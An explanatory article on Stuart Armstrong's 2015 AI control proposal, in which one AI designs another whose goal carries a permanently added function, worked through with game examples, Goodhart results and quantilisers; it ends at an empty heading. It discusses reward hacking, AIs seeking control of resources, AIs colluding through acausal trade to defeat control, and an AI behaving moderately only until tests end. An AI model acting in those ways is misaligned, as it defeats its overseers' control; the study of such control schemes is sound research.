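# Controlling an AI's goals with a second AI that carries a permanently added utility function

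## The 2015 proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI control is the part of AI safety research that aims to keep an AI within safe limits even when its builders have described its goal imperfectly. On 12 February 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a short proposal of this kind on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI risk. In it, one AI designs a second AI without knowing what goal the second will pursue. The builders then give the second AI that goal, with another goal permanently added. Armstrong hoped that the first AI, not knowing the goal, would build a second AI that pursues its goal without going to extremes. He called the idea "AI-created pseudo-deontology", after deontology, the family of ethical theories that judge acts by rules and not only by results.

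### Utility functions and maximisers

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the result of an act is uncertain, the agent calculates the act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". One of the article's examples is a doctor's appointment, which may catch a disease early or waste the patient's money.

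For example, suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that she has a hidden illness. She assigns a utility of 100 to staying at home in good health, 95 to going for a check-up and learning that nothing is wrong, 70 to going and catching the illness early, and −100 to staying at home with the illness. Going has an expected utility of 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70 = 93.75. Staying has 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, so she goes. If the chance of illness were 1%, going would have an expected utility of 94.75 and staying 98, so she would stay at home.

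A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Doubling all four of the woman's numbers would change neither decision, because a maximiser only compares totals. But if a second utility function is added to the first, the relative size of their numbers determines which one governs the choice.

### Why a slightly wrong goal can do great harm

Three months before Armstrong's post, Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system maximising an objective that covers only some of the variables in its world will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Armstrong later gave the example of a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, with no instructions about traffic rules or the survival of the passengers.

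Milder versions occur in trained systems. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly and gave it an extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. As DeepMind (2020) recounts, the best policy under that reward was to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, turns Russell's remark into theorems. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the agent's goal, called the proxy, includes only some of them. The agent gains by moving resources from the omitted attributes to the included ones. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. A second theorem shows that, for any level of true utility, however low, optimising the proxy ends below that level if the lowest possible value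 of an omitted attribute is low enough.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study a goal that is wrong in a few places, rather than one that leaves something out. Their simplest model has a finite number of world states, each with a human value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from the human ones on at most a certain share of states. They call the agent's value function catastrophic if, as optimising power grows without limit, the expected human value falls to that of the worst state. If people rate no state as a perfect 1, only a guaranteed exact match on every state rules out all catastrophic functions. If people rate 20 states out of 100 as perfect (and use at least three different values in all), a catastrophic function becomes possible only when the guarantee allows errors on at least 21 states.

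Their illustration is a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent sets two switches. The last column here is simple subtraction.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three outcomes in four, but a maximiser with these values crashes the trains. The result depends heavily on how hard the agent optimises. One optimiser in the paper starts from a set of probabilities and multiplies the probability of each state by e raised to k times the agent's value for it, where k is optimising power. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If all states in this table start out equally likely, the expected value to people is 0.50 at k = 0,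 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and under 0.01 at k = 50. An agent with the correct values would reach 0.87 at k = 10. Cross and colleagues take results like these as a reason to favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantiliser, which picks from the top fraction of its available actions instead of always taking the best one.

Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic function can pass the builders' check, but not that a typical faulty function is catastrophic. Armstrong later wrote, in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, that Russell's claim is "not immediately obvious". He thought it likely where maximising drives variables to values that people would not normally encounter, and less clear where the goal only requires them to take plausible values.

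### What Armstrong proposed

Armstrong's post opens with the claim that people often prefer leaders who follow deontological rules, because people whose interests differ from their own find such leaders harder to manipulate. A leader who judges every case by its consequences will break a promise once somebody persuades him that the consequences favour it, but such persuasion works less well on a leader who simply keeps promises. Armstrong saw a similar contrast in statistics, between frequentist methods and Bayesian ones, which start from a prior belief. One commenter doubted the premise and thought people want leaders to follow a rule whenever possible, except when it leads to a bad outcome.

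Armstrong saw a benefit in rule-following, which was that a mismatch of values should not end in disaster. He proposed using another AI to provide this benefit, instead of writing rules into the first. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that the link between rule-based morality and safe behaviour is weaker than many had hoped.

His scheme has three agents. The designer, A, has the task of maximising the intended goal, a utility function u that the builders want served. A does not yet know what u is, and the only thing it can do is create B. The acting AI, B, will operate in the world. It receives a utility function v, the received goal, which the builders form by adding another function to the intended one:

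v = u + w

Armstrong called w "nasty noise". The third agent, C, is an adversary that wants u to be as low as possible. C has B's code and the set of functions v may come from, and it picks the v that is worst for u. Armstrong added that C need not exist, as long as A designs B as though C were going to choose v.

If A builds B as an ordinary maximiser, C can work out from the code what B would do with each possible v, and choose the w that makes B's preferred option the worst one for u. The "Difference" column in the junction table is the kind of w that C would look for. It is zero except in a crash, and the agent's column is the resulting v. B has only the totals, so it can't tell from the four numbers that the 1.0 was added. A scores badly, so it has a reason to build something other than a maximiser. Armstrong expected a B that follows its motivation "to some extent, but not to extreme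 amounts". Such a B would avoid sacrificing what any one component of v values, because that component might be the original u.

Cross and colleagues did not study this design, so their theorems bear on it only by analogy. The analogy is still uncomfortable, because they ask what happens when builders fail to give an agent the right goal, and Armstrong has the builders deliberately give B a wrong one. A maximiser of v would face every problem their results describe. B's restraint therefore has to come from the way A builds it, and w mainly gives A a reason to build it that way.

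Armstrong considered and rejected v = max(u, w), which scores each outcome by the larger of the two values. He chose the sum because, with a suitable w, an agent can maximise v while sacrificing u completely, and he wanted A to face that threat. He does not explain in the post why the max rule would threaten u less, and at the junction it would not, because it scores the crash at 1.0 and sending both trains straight at 0.9.

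### The question about permanence

The LessWrong copy of the post drew 35 comments, and one short exchange clarified what w is. A reader liked the idea of extra agents but could not see how anyone would implement it, and asked whether w was just random noise added to the maximum value of u. If so, w might act only as a limiter, and the AI would end up near the original maximum once the noise had fallen close to zero. Simulated annealing, a search method, uses noise in this way. It makes random moves at first to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution, then makes fewer and fewer.

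Armstrong replied that specifying v was part of the challenge, but that the noise he meant was another utility function, permanently added to u. This noise would not decrease, because it was "a permanent feature of v".

That fixes the formula but does not determine what B does. If w gave the crash 0.5 instead of 1.0, the received goal would still rank the crash below sending both trains straight, and B would behave as it would with u alone. A permanent w can also undergo fading, in which it stays in the formula but has less and less effect on behaviour. Suppose that u counted trains delivered and that B found ways to deliver thousands more of them, while w never rose above 1. Fewer of B's choices would then depend on w. The opposite failure is distortion, in which w changes behaviour so much that B sacrifices the intended goal, as it does when w gives the crash 1.0.

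The reader's question and Armstrong's answer treat two separate problems as one. The first is whether adding a function limits B's behaviour at all, and the second is whether anyone can specify w so that it neither fades nor distorts. Solving the second would not solve the first. If w gives 0.3 to the outcome in which only train 2 turns, and nothing to the rest, that outcome now scores 1.0. B therefore sends train 2 round the bend, which lowers the score on the intended goal by 0.2. The function w has a real effect and the harm is small, but B maximises the new sum as single-mindedly as it maximised the original goal.

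A's ignorance of u doesn't produce moderation on its own either. Another commenter considered an agent that thinks it 51% likely that its goal is to make paperclips and 49% likely that its goal is to destroy them, with a button for each. Pressing "make" has an expected utility of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and pressing "destroy" has −0.02, so the agent keeps pressing "make", as it would if it were certain that its goal was to make paperclips. Armstrong pointed out that an agent that expects to learn its goal tomorrow will be willing to wait, but that it will want control of the paperclip factories in the meantime, whichever goal it turns out to have. If ignorance alone doesn't remove the incentive to seek control, the pressure towards a gentler B has to come from C's threat to choose the worst w.

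The post works out very little of this. Its only mathematics is the sum and the rejected alternative to it. Armstrong did not say which functions C may choose from, how large w may be relative to u, or what sorts of B the designer can build, all of which a worked game between the three agents would need. He gave no example, proof or test, and closed by asking whether readers thought the idea could be implemented or improved. When a reader asked about AIs with no utility function, he answered that they tend not to be stable, but that his design might produce something close to what the reader had in mind, an AI that has a utility function but is not a mindless maximiser.

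He had written the post just before a two-day retreat on AI control. Armstrong's (2015) index of ideas from the retreat, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, appeared on 5 March. It begins with the stock objections to such proposals, several of which apply to this one: the proposal is not well defined, restrictions encourage an AI to hack them, and a design may not survive self-modification or the creation of subagents (further agents that an AI builds or directs to act for it). Armstrong's guiding rule in the index was that anyone who wants a property in an AI has to define it and then code it. The added-function scheme is not among the index's sixteen main ideas, but one of them, Armstrong's design for a satisficer (an agent content with a good enough result), also gives a role to a designer.

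## Giving the three AIs their knowledge, goals and order of moves

Armstrong did not work his scheme through as a game, but his post describes enough of one to set it up. It has four steps:

1. The designer, A, writes a rule for B. The rule takes any received goal v and turns it into a way of acting. "Do whatever scores highest on v" is one such rule, and it makes B a maximiser.
2. The adversary, C, reads the rule. It knows the intended goal u, and it picks the added function w from the candidate set, the collection of functions that the builders allow.
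3. B receives the sum, v = u + w, and acts on it as its rule directs.
4. A's score is the value of u that results. C's score is the same number with a minus sign.

| Agent | What it knows | What it must not have |
|---|---|---|
| A, the designer | The goals that u might be, and the candidate set | Knowledge of u or w |
| B, the acting AI | v | Knowledge of which part of v is u |
| C, the adversary | u, B's rule and the candidate set | Any way of making a deal with A or B |

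If A knew u, it could write a rule that ignores v and maximises u, and w would have no effect. If A knew w, it could tell B to subtract w from v. B must also be unable to separate u from w, because A would write a rule that starts by looking for u. This condition is the hardest to maintain, since B acts in the world and can gather evidence. It might find the builders' notes, or watch which of its early results please them. Armstrong's post doesn't cover how to prevent this.

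But C has to know u, or it could only pick w blindly. It also has to move after A. If C picked w before B's rule existed, A would only need to prepare for the w it expected. Moving after A lets C read the rule and look for the rule's particular weakness.

### Two jobs and 100 units of effort

Suppose B can divide 100 units of effort between mending roads and clearing drains. The intended goal u values only one of these jobs, and A thinks either is equally likely. Each unit of effort on that job adds either 1.0 or 1.2 to u, again with equal chances. The added function w values only the other job, also at 1.0 or 1.2 per unit. B therefore sees a value per unit for each job but cannot tell from v which value came from u.

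A compares two rules. Under one, B is a maximiser, which puts all its effort into the job with the higher number and splits it evenly if the numbers are equal. Under the other, B is a splitter, which gives each job 50 units whatever the numbers are.

| u's number | w's number | Maximiser's effort on u's job | Maximiser's score on u | Splitter's score on u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
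| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

If the builders draw w's number at random, the four rows are equally likely. The maximiser averages 57.5 on u and the splitter 55, so A builds the maximiser. If C picks w's number instead, it picks 1.2 whenever A has built the maximiser. The score on u is then 0 when u's number is 1.0 and 60 when it is 1.2, an average of 30. The splitter still averages 55, so A builds the splitter.

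A could also build an intermediate B that gives a share s of its effort to the job with the higher number and splits ties. For shares of a half or more, the average score on u is 52.5 + 5s when w's number is random and 80 − 50s when C picks it. A therefore wants s as large as possible when the number is random, and exactly a half when C picks it, because shares below a half also lower the score. Armstrong hoped for something closer to a B that somewhat favours the job with the higher number, but A has no reason to build one in this example.

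The restraint also sacrifices half of the intended goal, since with nothing added B would put all 100 units into u's job and average 110. A random w sacrifices nearly as much and doesn't restrain B at all. A knows equally little about u in both versions of the game, which differ only in who picks w's number. A's ignorance alone therefore need not limit B, and here the limit comes from the hostile choice of that number.

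### Ignorance without an adversary

One reader of Armstrong's post wondered whether there was a whole family of techniques in which an AI designs another AI while unsure of its own values. The reader thought this uncertainty would directly lead the designer to hedge its bets.

In the commenter's paperclip-button counterexample, the agent that favoured making paperclips 51 to 49 pressed "make" every time instead of dividing its presses in that proportion.

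*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) makes a similar argument about a robot on a row of three squares. One possible goal gives the robot a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives it a point for each turn on the right square. If the robot assigns 50.1% probability to the left-hand goal and 49.9% to the right-hand one, and can learn nothing further, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Even an agent that cared only about the right square would have accepted the policy of backing the likelier goal, if it had to decide before knowing which goal that would be. Moving back and forth to be fair to both goals would waste turns on the middle square, which earns no points.

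Uncertainty does change behaviour when an agent expects to learn more. The commenter with the buttons suggested that such an agent might build every paperclip with a secret self-destruct command, so that it could reverse course quickly. The agent wouldn't be holding back, though, because it would still want the paperclip factories, as Armstrong pointed out in the same exchange.

The reader who expected hedging was also reminded of the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing their society's principles without knowing their place in it or what they will value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these people want more rather than less of what Rawls called primary goods, such as powers, opportunities, income and wealth, because such things help with almost any plan of life. For the same reason, the paperclip factories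 appeal to an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. If anything, the comparison suggests that such an A would build a B that gathers resources.

Rawls got caution from a further step. He argued that people behind the veil should follow the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case, and so choose as if an enemy were going to assign their places. The economist John Harsanyi answered that people with no idea of the odds should treat every place as equally likely, and that they would then choose the principle of average utility. In the two-job game, A likewise chooses the maximiser if it assumes equal odds and the splitter if it assumes an enemy. But Rawls's caution benefits whoever ends up in the worst place, while the 50 units of effort that the splitter spends on w's job may benefit nobody.

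### Moderation from diminishing returns

The maximiser in the two-job game puts all its effort into one job because the hundredth unit of effort on a job is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that x units on a job are worth 10√x, multiplied by 1.0 or 1.2 as before. All 100 units on one job are still worth 100 or 120, but the first 25 produce half of that. When the multipliers differ, the maximiser now puts 59 units into the job with 1.2 and 41 into the job with 1.0, so it acts moderately even without an adversary.

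The maximiser averages 77.9 on u if w's number is random and 74.4 if C picks it, while the splitter averages 77.8. C can lower the maximiser's average by only 3.5 points, compared with 27.5 in the original game, so A has much less reason to care whether C exists.

Armstrong found the same effect with his robot. He made the reward on each square fall slowly, so that after n turns there, the next turn is worth 1/(log n + 1). With natural logarithms, that is about 0.18 after 100 turns and 0.07 after a million. If the robot also discounts the future, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares, however unequal their probabilities, as long as neither is zero. He thought this explains much of the fear of single-minded optimisers. Human values have diminishing returns, and a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both, but people tend to model such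 problems with rewards that never diminish.

One of his commenters stated the general condition using the trade-off curve, which gives the most an agent can achieve on one goal for each level of the other. If the curve bulges outwards, a compromise does well on both goals, and only strong confidence in one of them justifies an extreme. If the curve is straight, as in the original two-job game, a slight preference is enough to make the agent choose an extreme. Adding a single good compromise can also change the agent's best choice. When Armstrong added a square worth 0.7 to the left-hand goal and 0.5 to the right-hand one, the robot did best by staying there, because that square was worth 0.60 on average and the left square was worth only 0.50.

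To rely on this, the builders have to know how quickly the value of each thing falls off, and another commenter thought the exact shape might be hard to infer. Both parts of v also need to taper. If u's job has square-root returns and the number 1.0, but w gives the other job a flat 1.2 for every unit, the maximiser leaves only 17 units for u's job. It then scores 42 on u, compared with 64 if w had the same number but tapered. C would look for a flat w like this, so the builders would have to keep such functions out of the candidate set.

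### Whether C can be hypothetical

Armstrong allowed C to be imaginary, and the original two-job game gives an idea of how strongly A must then believe in C. Suppose A thinks there is a probability h that C will pick w's number, and otherwise expects a random draw. The maximiser then averages 57.5 − 27.5h, while the splitter averages 55 whatever h is. A therefore builds the splitter only if h is above 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that can design B may well be able to work out that nobody has built C, and it would then build the maximiser.

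In *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design*, posted on 11 March 2015, Armstrong admitted that his designs typically contained underdefined components, such as having an agent believe something incorrect or act as if it did. He argued that such components should be fundamentally easier to define than human happiness.

The builders could avoid the false belief by defining A's score as the value of u under whichever w in the candidate set lowers u most. A could then know that the real w will be random and still build the splitter, because draws of w that lower u less would not raise its score. C would be a step in calculating that score. Rawls's advice works the same way, since people can choose as if an enemy would assign their places without believing the enemy exists.

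With such a score, the worst w may be difficult to find in a large candidate set, and A may become far too timid. Rawls discussed a choice between a lottery that pays 0 or n and one that pays 1/n or 1. If n is 100, the maximin rule gives up a chance at 100 to guarantee at least 0.01. He defended the rule only for special circumstances, in which people have little basis for estimating probabilities, can live with the safe option, and could not accept the worst results of the others. He later said that the condition about probabilities mattered least. Builders who fear that an unrestrained B would do irreparable damage meet the last condition. Whether they can live with half of u, as the second requires, depends on what u is.

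### If A learns u early

A must not know u until it has finished creating B. Before then, a good guess at u is enough for A to undo the control. Afterward, A can learn u without doing any harm, because creating B was the only thing it could do.

Suppose A assigns probability p to road-mending being the job that u values. It could write a rule that has B mend roads whatever v turns out to be. B would then ignore v, so C's choice of w couldn't affect it, and the rule would average 110p. The splitter averages 55, so A prefers the fixed rule when p is above one half.

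This is a serious weakness in the two-job game, because A starts out exactly 50% confident in each job, and the two rules tie at that point. At 50.1%, the figure Armstrong chose for his robot, the fixed rule averages 55.1, and A builds a B that only mends roads. The hostile choice of w therefore produces restraint only while A's uncertainty is evenly split between the jobs. A longer list of possible goals makes the control more robust. If there were ten jobs and u were equally likely to value any of them, a B that did only one job would average 11, while a B that split its effort between the two jobs with numbers in v would still average 55. A's confidence in a single job would have to rise from 10% to more than 50% before A preferred a B that did only that job.

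B's own ignorance raises a related problem. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's robot, noted that the case for optimising the most likely goal assumes that the agent cannot learn which goal is right. When it can gather information, he wrote, optimising the most likely goal or the average of the candidates is almost always worse. A would realise this too, and could write a rule under which B splits its effort at first, investigates which part of v is u, and maximises u once it knows. B would then behave moderately in any test that ended before it found out.

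### If the hostile AIs bargain

Another reader compared the scheme to rule by two Roman consuls, each of whom could override the other's decisions. Adding u and w together gives neither utility function a veto, since in the two-job game a 1.2 outweighs a 1.0. Someone replied that Rome had conquered the Mediterranean world under its consuls. Two officials who can block each other restrain a state only where they disagree, and similarly C restrains A only while the two have nothing to gain from a deal.

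Rawls rules out bargaining behind the veil of ignorance by giving everyone the same general information and the same interests. That isn't possible in Armstrong's game, because C has to know u, A must not know it, and their interests are opposed. If C wants nothing except a low u, their opposed interests are enough to prevent a deal, since C would accept only deals that lower u and A would refuse them.

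This changes if C also values something else, as a C produced by training might. In the two-job game, a C that always picked 1.0 for w would let the maximiser average 85 on u, which is 30 more than the splitter gets. A would therefore offer C any favour that lowered u by less than 30 points in return for leniency, and it would build the maximiser. The score on u would rise, but the builders would lose the restrained B they wanted because they did not fully trust u. A would not need a private channel for the offer. C reads B's rule, so A can write into the rule that B will do C a favour whenever v shows that C has picked a mild w.

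Cutting off all contact might not be enough either, because of what decision theorists call acausal trade. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* explains that two agents that cannot interact may still cooperate if each knows that the other can somehow predict its behaviour. Caspar Oesterheld argues that agents who cooperate in this way should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions to get the full gains from trade. If A and C did this, they would no longer be opponents.

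Armstrong addressed this danger in *Acausal trade barriers*, also posted on 11 March 2015. He wrote that many of his ideas required AIs to be antagonistic towards each other, at least hypothetically, and could fail if the AIs traded. He said he was still quite confused by acausal trade and worked with a simpler problem.

In this example, an AI called Clippy values only paperclips and another called Stapley values only staples. They have no contact, but they are identical apart from their goals and locations, so each can expect the other to choose as it does. Each can cooperate by making ten of the item the other values, or defect by making one of the item it values itself. Mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each and mutual defection is worth 1, so they cooperate.

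Armstrong then supposed that Clippy switches on only if some event X occurs, and that X is almost certain. He replaced Clippy's utility function p, the number of paperclips, with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

where the subtracted term is the number of paperclips to expect if X does not occur and Clippy never switches on. If the two AIs are cooperators, that number is 10, because Stapley has no way of knowing that Clippy is missing and makes the paperclips anyway. So p′ comes to about 0. If they are defectors, nobody makes paperclips in Clippy's absence, and p′ comes to 1. After the same change to Stapley's utility function, both of them defect.

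One commenter complained that this was true by construction, since whoever writes the utility functions can obviously make the agents defect. Armstrong replied that the formula removes whatever an agent gains from acausal trade and preserves what it gains by its own direct actions. Another commenter feared that an agent with such a goal would replace the other paperclip makers with its own subagents to increase its share of the impact. Armstrong thought that defining X as the agent's creation rather than its existence avoided the problem. A third asked whether Stapley could check if Clippy had p or p′, because otherwise the change might not affect what Stapley does. Armstrong answered only that Stapley would have a probability estimate.

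Even if the barrier works as he hoped, A could still write an offer into B's rule. If A had never switched on, there would have been no rule and no offer, so the subtracted term would not include A's gain from the deal. Scoring A on the worst w in the candidate set blocks that route, because calculating a minimum involves no agent with a second goal for A to appeal to.

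## Choosing which functions may be added

If A's score depends on the worst w in the candidate set, the builders' most important decision is which functions to include. The set needs to be broad enough to give A a reason to build something gentler than a maximiser, but narrow enough that B can still learn something about u from v.

### If C may use any function

If the builders put no limit on w, C can choose any goal g and set w = g − u, so that B receives u + (g − u) = g. At the railway junction, g could give 1.0 to the crash and 0 to the other outcomes, whatever people wanted from the trains.

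A can then do no better than build a B that ignores v. Whatever rule A writes for B, and whatever u is, C can arrange for B to receive one fixed goal, g₀. The rule therefore can't score more on u than the act it chooses in response to g₀, which is the same act for every u. So A's average score is no higher than if B always performed that act, which A could have told B to do. A's best option is the single act with the highest average score across the goals that u might be. In the game with two jobs, that average is 55.

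A useful candidate set must therefore let B distinguish some intended goals from others. B can't distinguish u₁ from u₂ if the set contains functions w₁ and w₂ for which u₁ + w₁ = u₂ + w₂. Builders who need B to treat u₁ and u₂ differently can check that no two functions in the set differ by u₁ − u₂.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* has a similar result for a robot whose owner can replace its goal or switch it off at regular intervals. If the robot might pursue its goal in the most damaging way possible, the owner can guarantee no more than a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately. The paper gets a better guarantee only by assuming that the robot wastes nothing, meaning that it gives up one thing only to get more of another. Armstrong's builders need a comparable assumption about C.

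### If every function is small

The simplest limit is a cap. Suppose w never rises above b or falls below −b. Let x be the outcome that is best for u, and let y be the outcome that a maximiser of v chooses. Since B chose y over x,

u(y) + w(y) ≥ u(x) + w(x)

and so

u(x) − u(y) ≤ w(y) − w(x) ≤ b − (−b) = 2b.

The maximiser therefore loses at most 2b of u. The same holds when results are uncertain, because an average of numbers between −b and b is also between −b and b.

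At the junction, sending both trains straight is worth 0.9 to people and the crash is worth 0. If b is 0.4, the loss can't exceed 0.8, so C can't cause the crash. C's best option is to add 0.4 to the outcome in which only train 1 turns and subtract 0.4 from the rest. B then assigns 0.8 to that outcome and at most 0.5 to any other, so it chooses an outcome worth 0.5 less to people than sending both trains straight.

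The proof also shows why a small cap hardly limits B. If a moderate plan scores more than 2b below the best plan on u, no w in the set can make a maximiser adopt it. A would have no reason to build a gentler B either. Suppose the builders judge B by the lowest value of u consistent with v, which is v(y) − b for any outcome y. Since b is the same for every outcome, the outcome with the highest v also has the highest guaranteed u, so A builds a maximiser.

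The 2b guarantee covers only what u measures. If seizing a factory scores 99 on u and renting it scores 100, B will seize it when w adds 0.6 to seizing and subtracts 0.6 from renting.

### The sum compared with the larger of the two

Armstrong saw v = u + w as a greater threat to u than v = max(u, w), but an agent can sacrifice u completely under either rule. Suppose B plans how to use a field, and u is the amount of wheat grown. If B plants the whole field with wheat, u is 10. If B mixes wheat and solar panels, u is 6, and if B installs only panels, u is 0.

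| w for wheat, mixture, panels | Sum | B's choice | Larger value | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 9 | 10, 11, 9 | Mixture | 10, 6, 9 | Wheat |
| 0, 7, 12 | 10, 13, 12 | Mixture | 10, 7, 12 | Panels |
| 0, 5, 20 | 10, 11, 20 | Panels | 10, 6, 20 | Panels |

In the last row, u is abandoned under both rules. In the middle row, the max rule does more damage than the sum rule because it doesn't count the 6 points of wheat that make the mixture attractive.

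Armstrong's claim holds if C chooses w. Suppose w may take any value from 0 up to some cap. Under the sum, C can force any plan that falls short of the best wheat score by less than the cap. Under the max rule, C can do nothing while the cap is below 10, and can force any plan once the cap is above 10. So the sum is at least as dangerous as the max rule at every cap, and more dangerous at low caps.

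The max rule also has a technical flaw, because it requires the builders to choose an arbitrary zero point for u. Adding 100 to every value of u does not change what a maximiser of u or u + w would do, but under the max rule it would make w irrelevant, since no w in the table comes near 100.

### If w is occasionally enormous

Builders might prefer to draw w at random from a wide range and accept that it will sometimes be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward that equals true utility plus an error, the same form as v = u + w. Most of its positive results assume that the error is independent of the utility, so they apply to a random w but not to one that C picks.

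The results depend on how rare extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as with financial returns. An error with a normal distribution is light-tailed.

In one model, the agent picks at random among the options whose v is above a threshold, and a higher threshold represents stronger optimisation. If the tail of w is thin enough and u has no upper limit, the average u of the chosen options rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the tail of w is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of u, the average u falls back to what it was before any optimisation.

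The table below gives the results for a normally distributed u with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The light-tailed w has the same distribution. The heavy-tailed w exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x².

| Threshold on v | Average u with light-tailed w | Average u with heavy-tailed w |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

If u and w are both normally distributed and their total is 10, each most likely contributes about 5. If w is heavy-tailed, it is far more likely that w is about 10 and u has an ordinary value. Mild optimisation helps in both cases, but strong optimisation helps only when both are normally distributed.

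Kwa and his co-authors asked whether a common safeguard in training language models would prevent this. Developers reward the model for answers that people rate highly, and penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero if nothing has changed. With light-tailed, independent errors, relaxing this penalty raises true utility without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, an agent can get an enormous reward with almost no penalty. Under the heavy-tailed w in the table, an act with w above 10,000 normally occurs once in 100 million times. If B performed such acts once in a thousand times and otherwise behaved as before, its average w would rise by about 20, while its KL divergence would be only about 0.01.

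Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are programs that learn to score a language model's answers. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 strings of text from the language model Llama 7B-chat. A search for strings with unusually high scores found nothing that an agent could easily exploit. The researchers acknowledge that the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and that light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

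A hostile w breaks the independence assumption, because C looks at u before choosing. In one of the paper's examples, u is normally distributed and the error depends on it. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of u, but it is nonzero only where u lies between −1 and 1. Options with a very high v then come almost entirely from that range. The paper puts their average u at 0 in the limit, but a direct calculation gives 1, because a slightly smaller error is enough to reach the same v when u is near 1. In either case, the gain in u stops growing however hard the agent optimises.

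A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but bounding can remove useful incentives. If developers clip a stock-trading agent's profits to a fixed range, for example, the agent has no incentive to take account of huge gains and losses. Armstrong's builders have an advantage because they choose w and can bound it without clipping u.

### Limiting the average of w instead of its peak

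Capping the size of w gives A no reason to build a gentler B, because C can mislead B by the same amount about every act. A changes B's design when C can make a few acts look far better than they are but can't do so for many. The builders can arrange this by limiting the average size of w across ordinary behaviour without limiting its peak.

The quantiliser is a good response to such a set. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this design by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantiliser needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each act in ordinary behaviour and could be based on how likely a person would be to perform it. The quantiliser ranks the acts by expected utility and picks at random from the top share of the distribution, such as the top 10%.

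Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely acts with an average harm of 1, so the total harm is 1,000. If an enemy puts all the harm on the act that looks best, a maximiser's harm is 1,000. A quantiliser that uses the top 10% picks each of the 100 best-looking acts with probability 1/100, so its average harm is at most 1,000/100 = 10, however the enemy divides the total. In general, a quantiliser that uses a top share q makes no act more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, so its average harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. According to MIRI's announcement, quantilising is optimal among the strategies that limit harm in this way.

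The same reasoning applies to Armstrong's w, although w is part of the goal that B receives, whereas the agent's utility function omits Taylor's harm. Let P be the probabilities that a quantiliser uses when it receives v, and let R be the ones it would use if it received u alone. P is the best choice for v under the limit that also applies to R, so the average v is at least as high under P as under R. The average u under R can therefore exceed the average u under P by at most the sum of (P − R) × w over all acts. P and R both lie between 0 and 1/q times the base probability, so the loss on u is at most m/q, where m is the average size of w.

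For example, suppose the 1,000 acts have u-scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 99.9, and the size of w can average at most 1. C then has 1,000 points to distribute. Against a maximiser, C needs to add only about 100 of them to the worst act. The table gives the average u that B achieves for different shares.

| B picks at random from | Average u with nothing added | Average u against the worst w |
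|---|---|---|
| The best act only (a maximiser) | 100 | 0 |
| The top 1% | 99 | Under 1 |
| The top 10% | 95 | 85 |
| The top 14% | 93 | 86 |
| The top 50% | 75 | 73 |
| All acts | 50 | 50 |

If A must choose one of these designs and its score depends on the worst w, it builds the B that uses the top 14%. This B pursues its goal considerably without going to extremes, as Armstrong hoped. It also gives up only 7 points when nobody interferes, much less than the half of u that the splitter gives up in the game with two jobs.

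The numbers are favourable because the u-scores are evenly spaced. If only one act in 1,000 could cure a disease and the others were useless, a quantiliser that picked at random from the top 10% would have a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the cure.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. According to MIRI, quantilisers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary acts tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition causes trouble partly because the increases in probability multiply. If B quantilises each of ten successive choices at 10%, some sequences of acts could become ten billion times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, which would make the guarantee worthless. To avoid this, B would have to quantilise whole plans instead of single steps.

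### Random choice as protection against changed rewards

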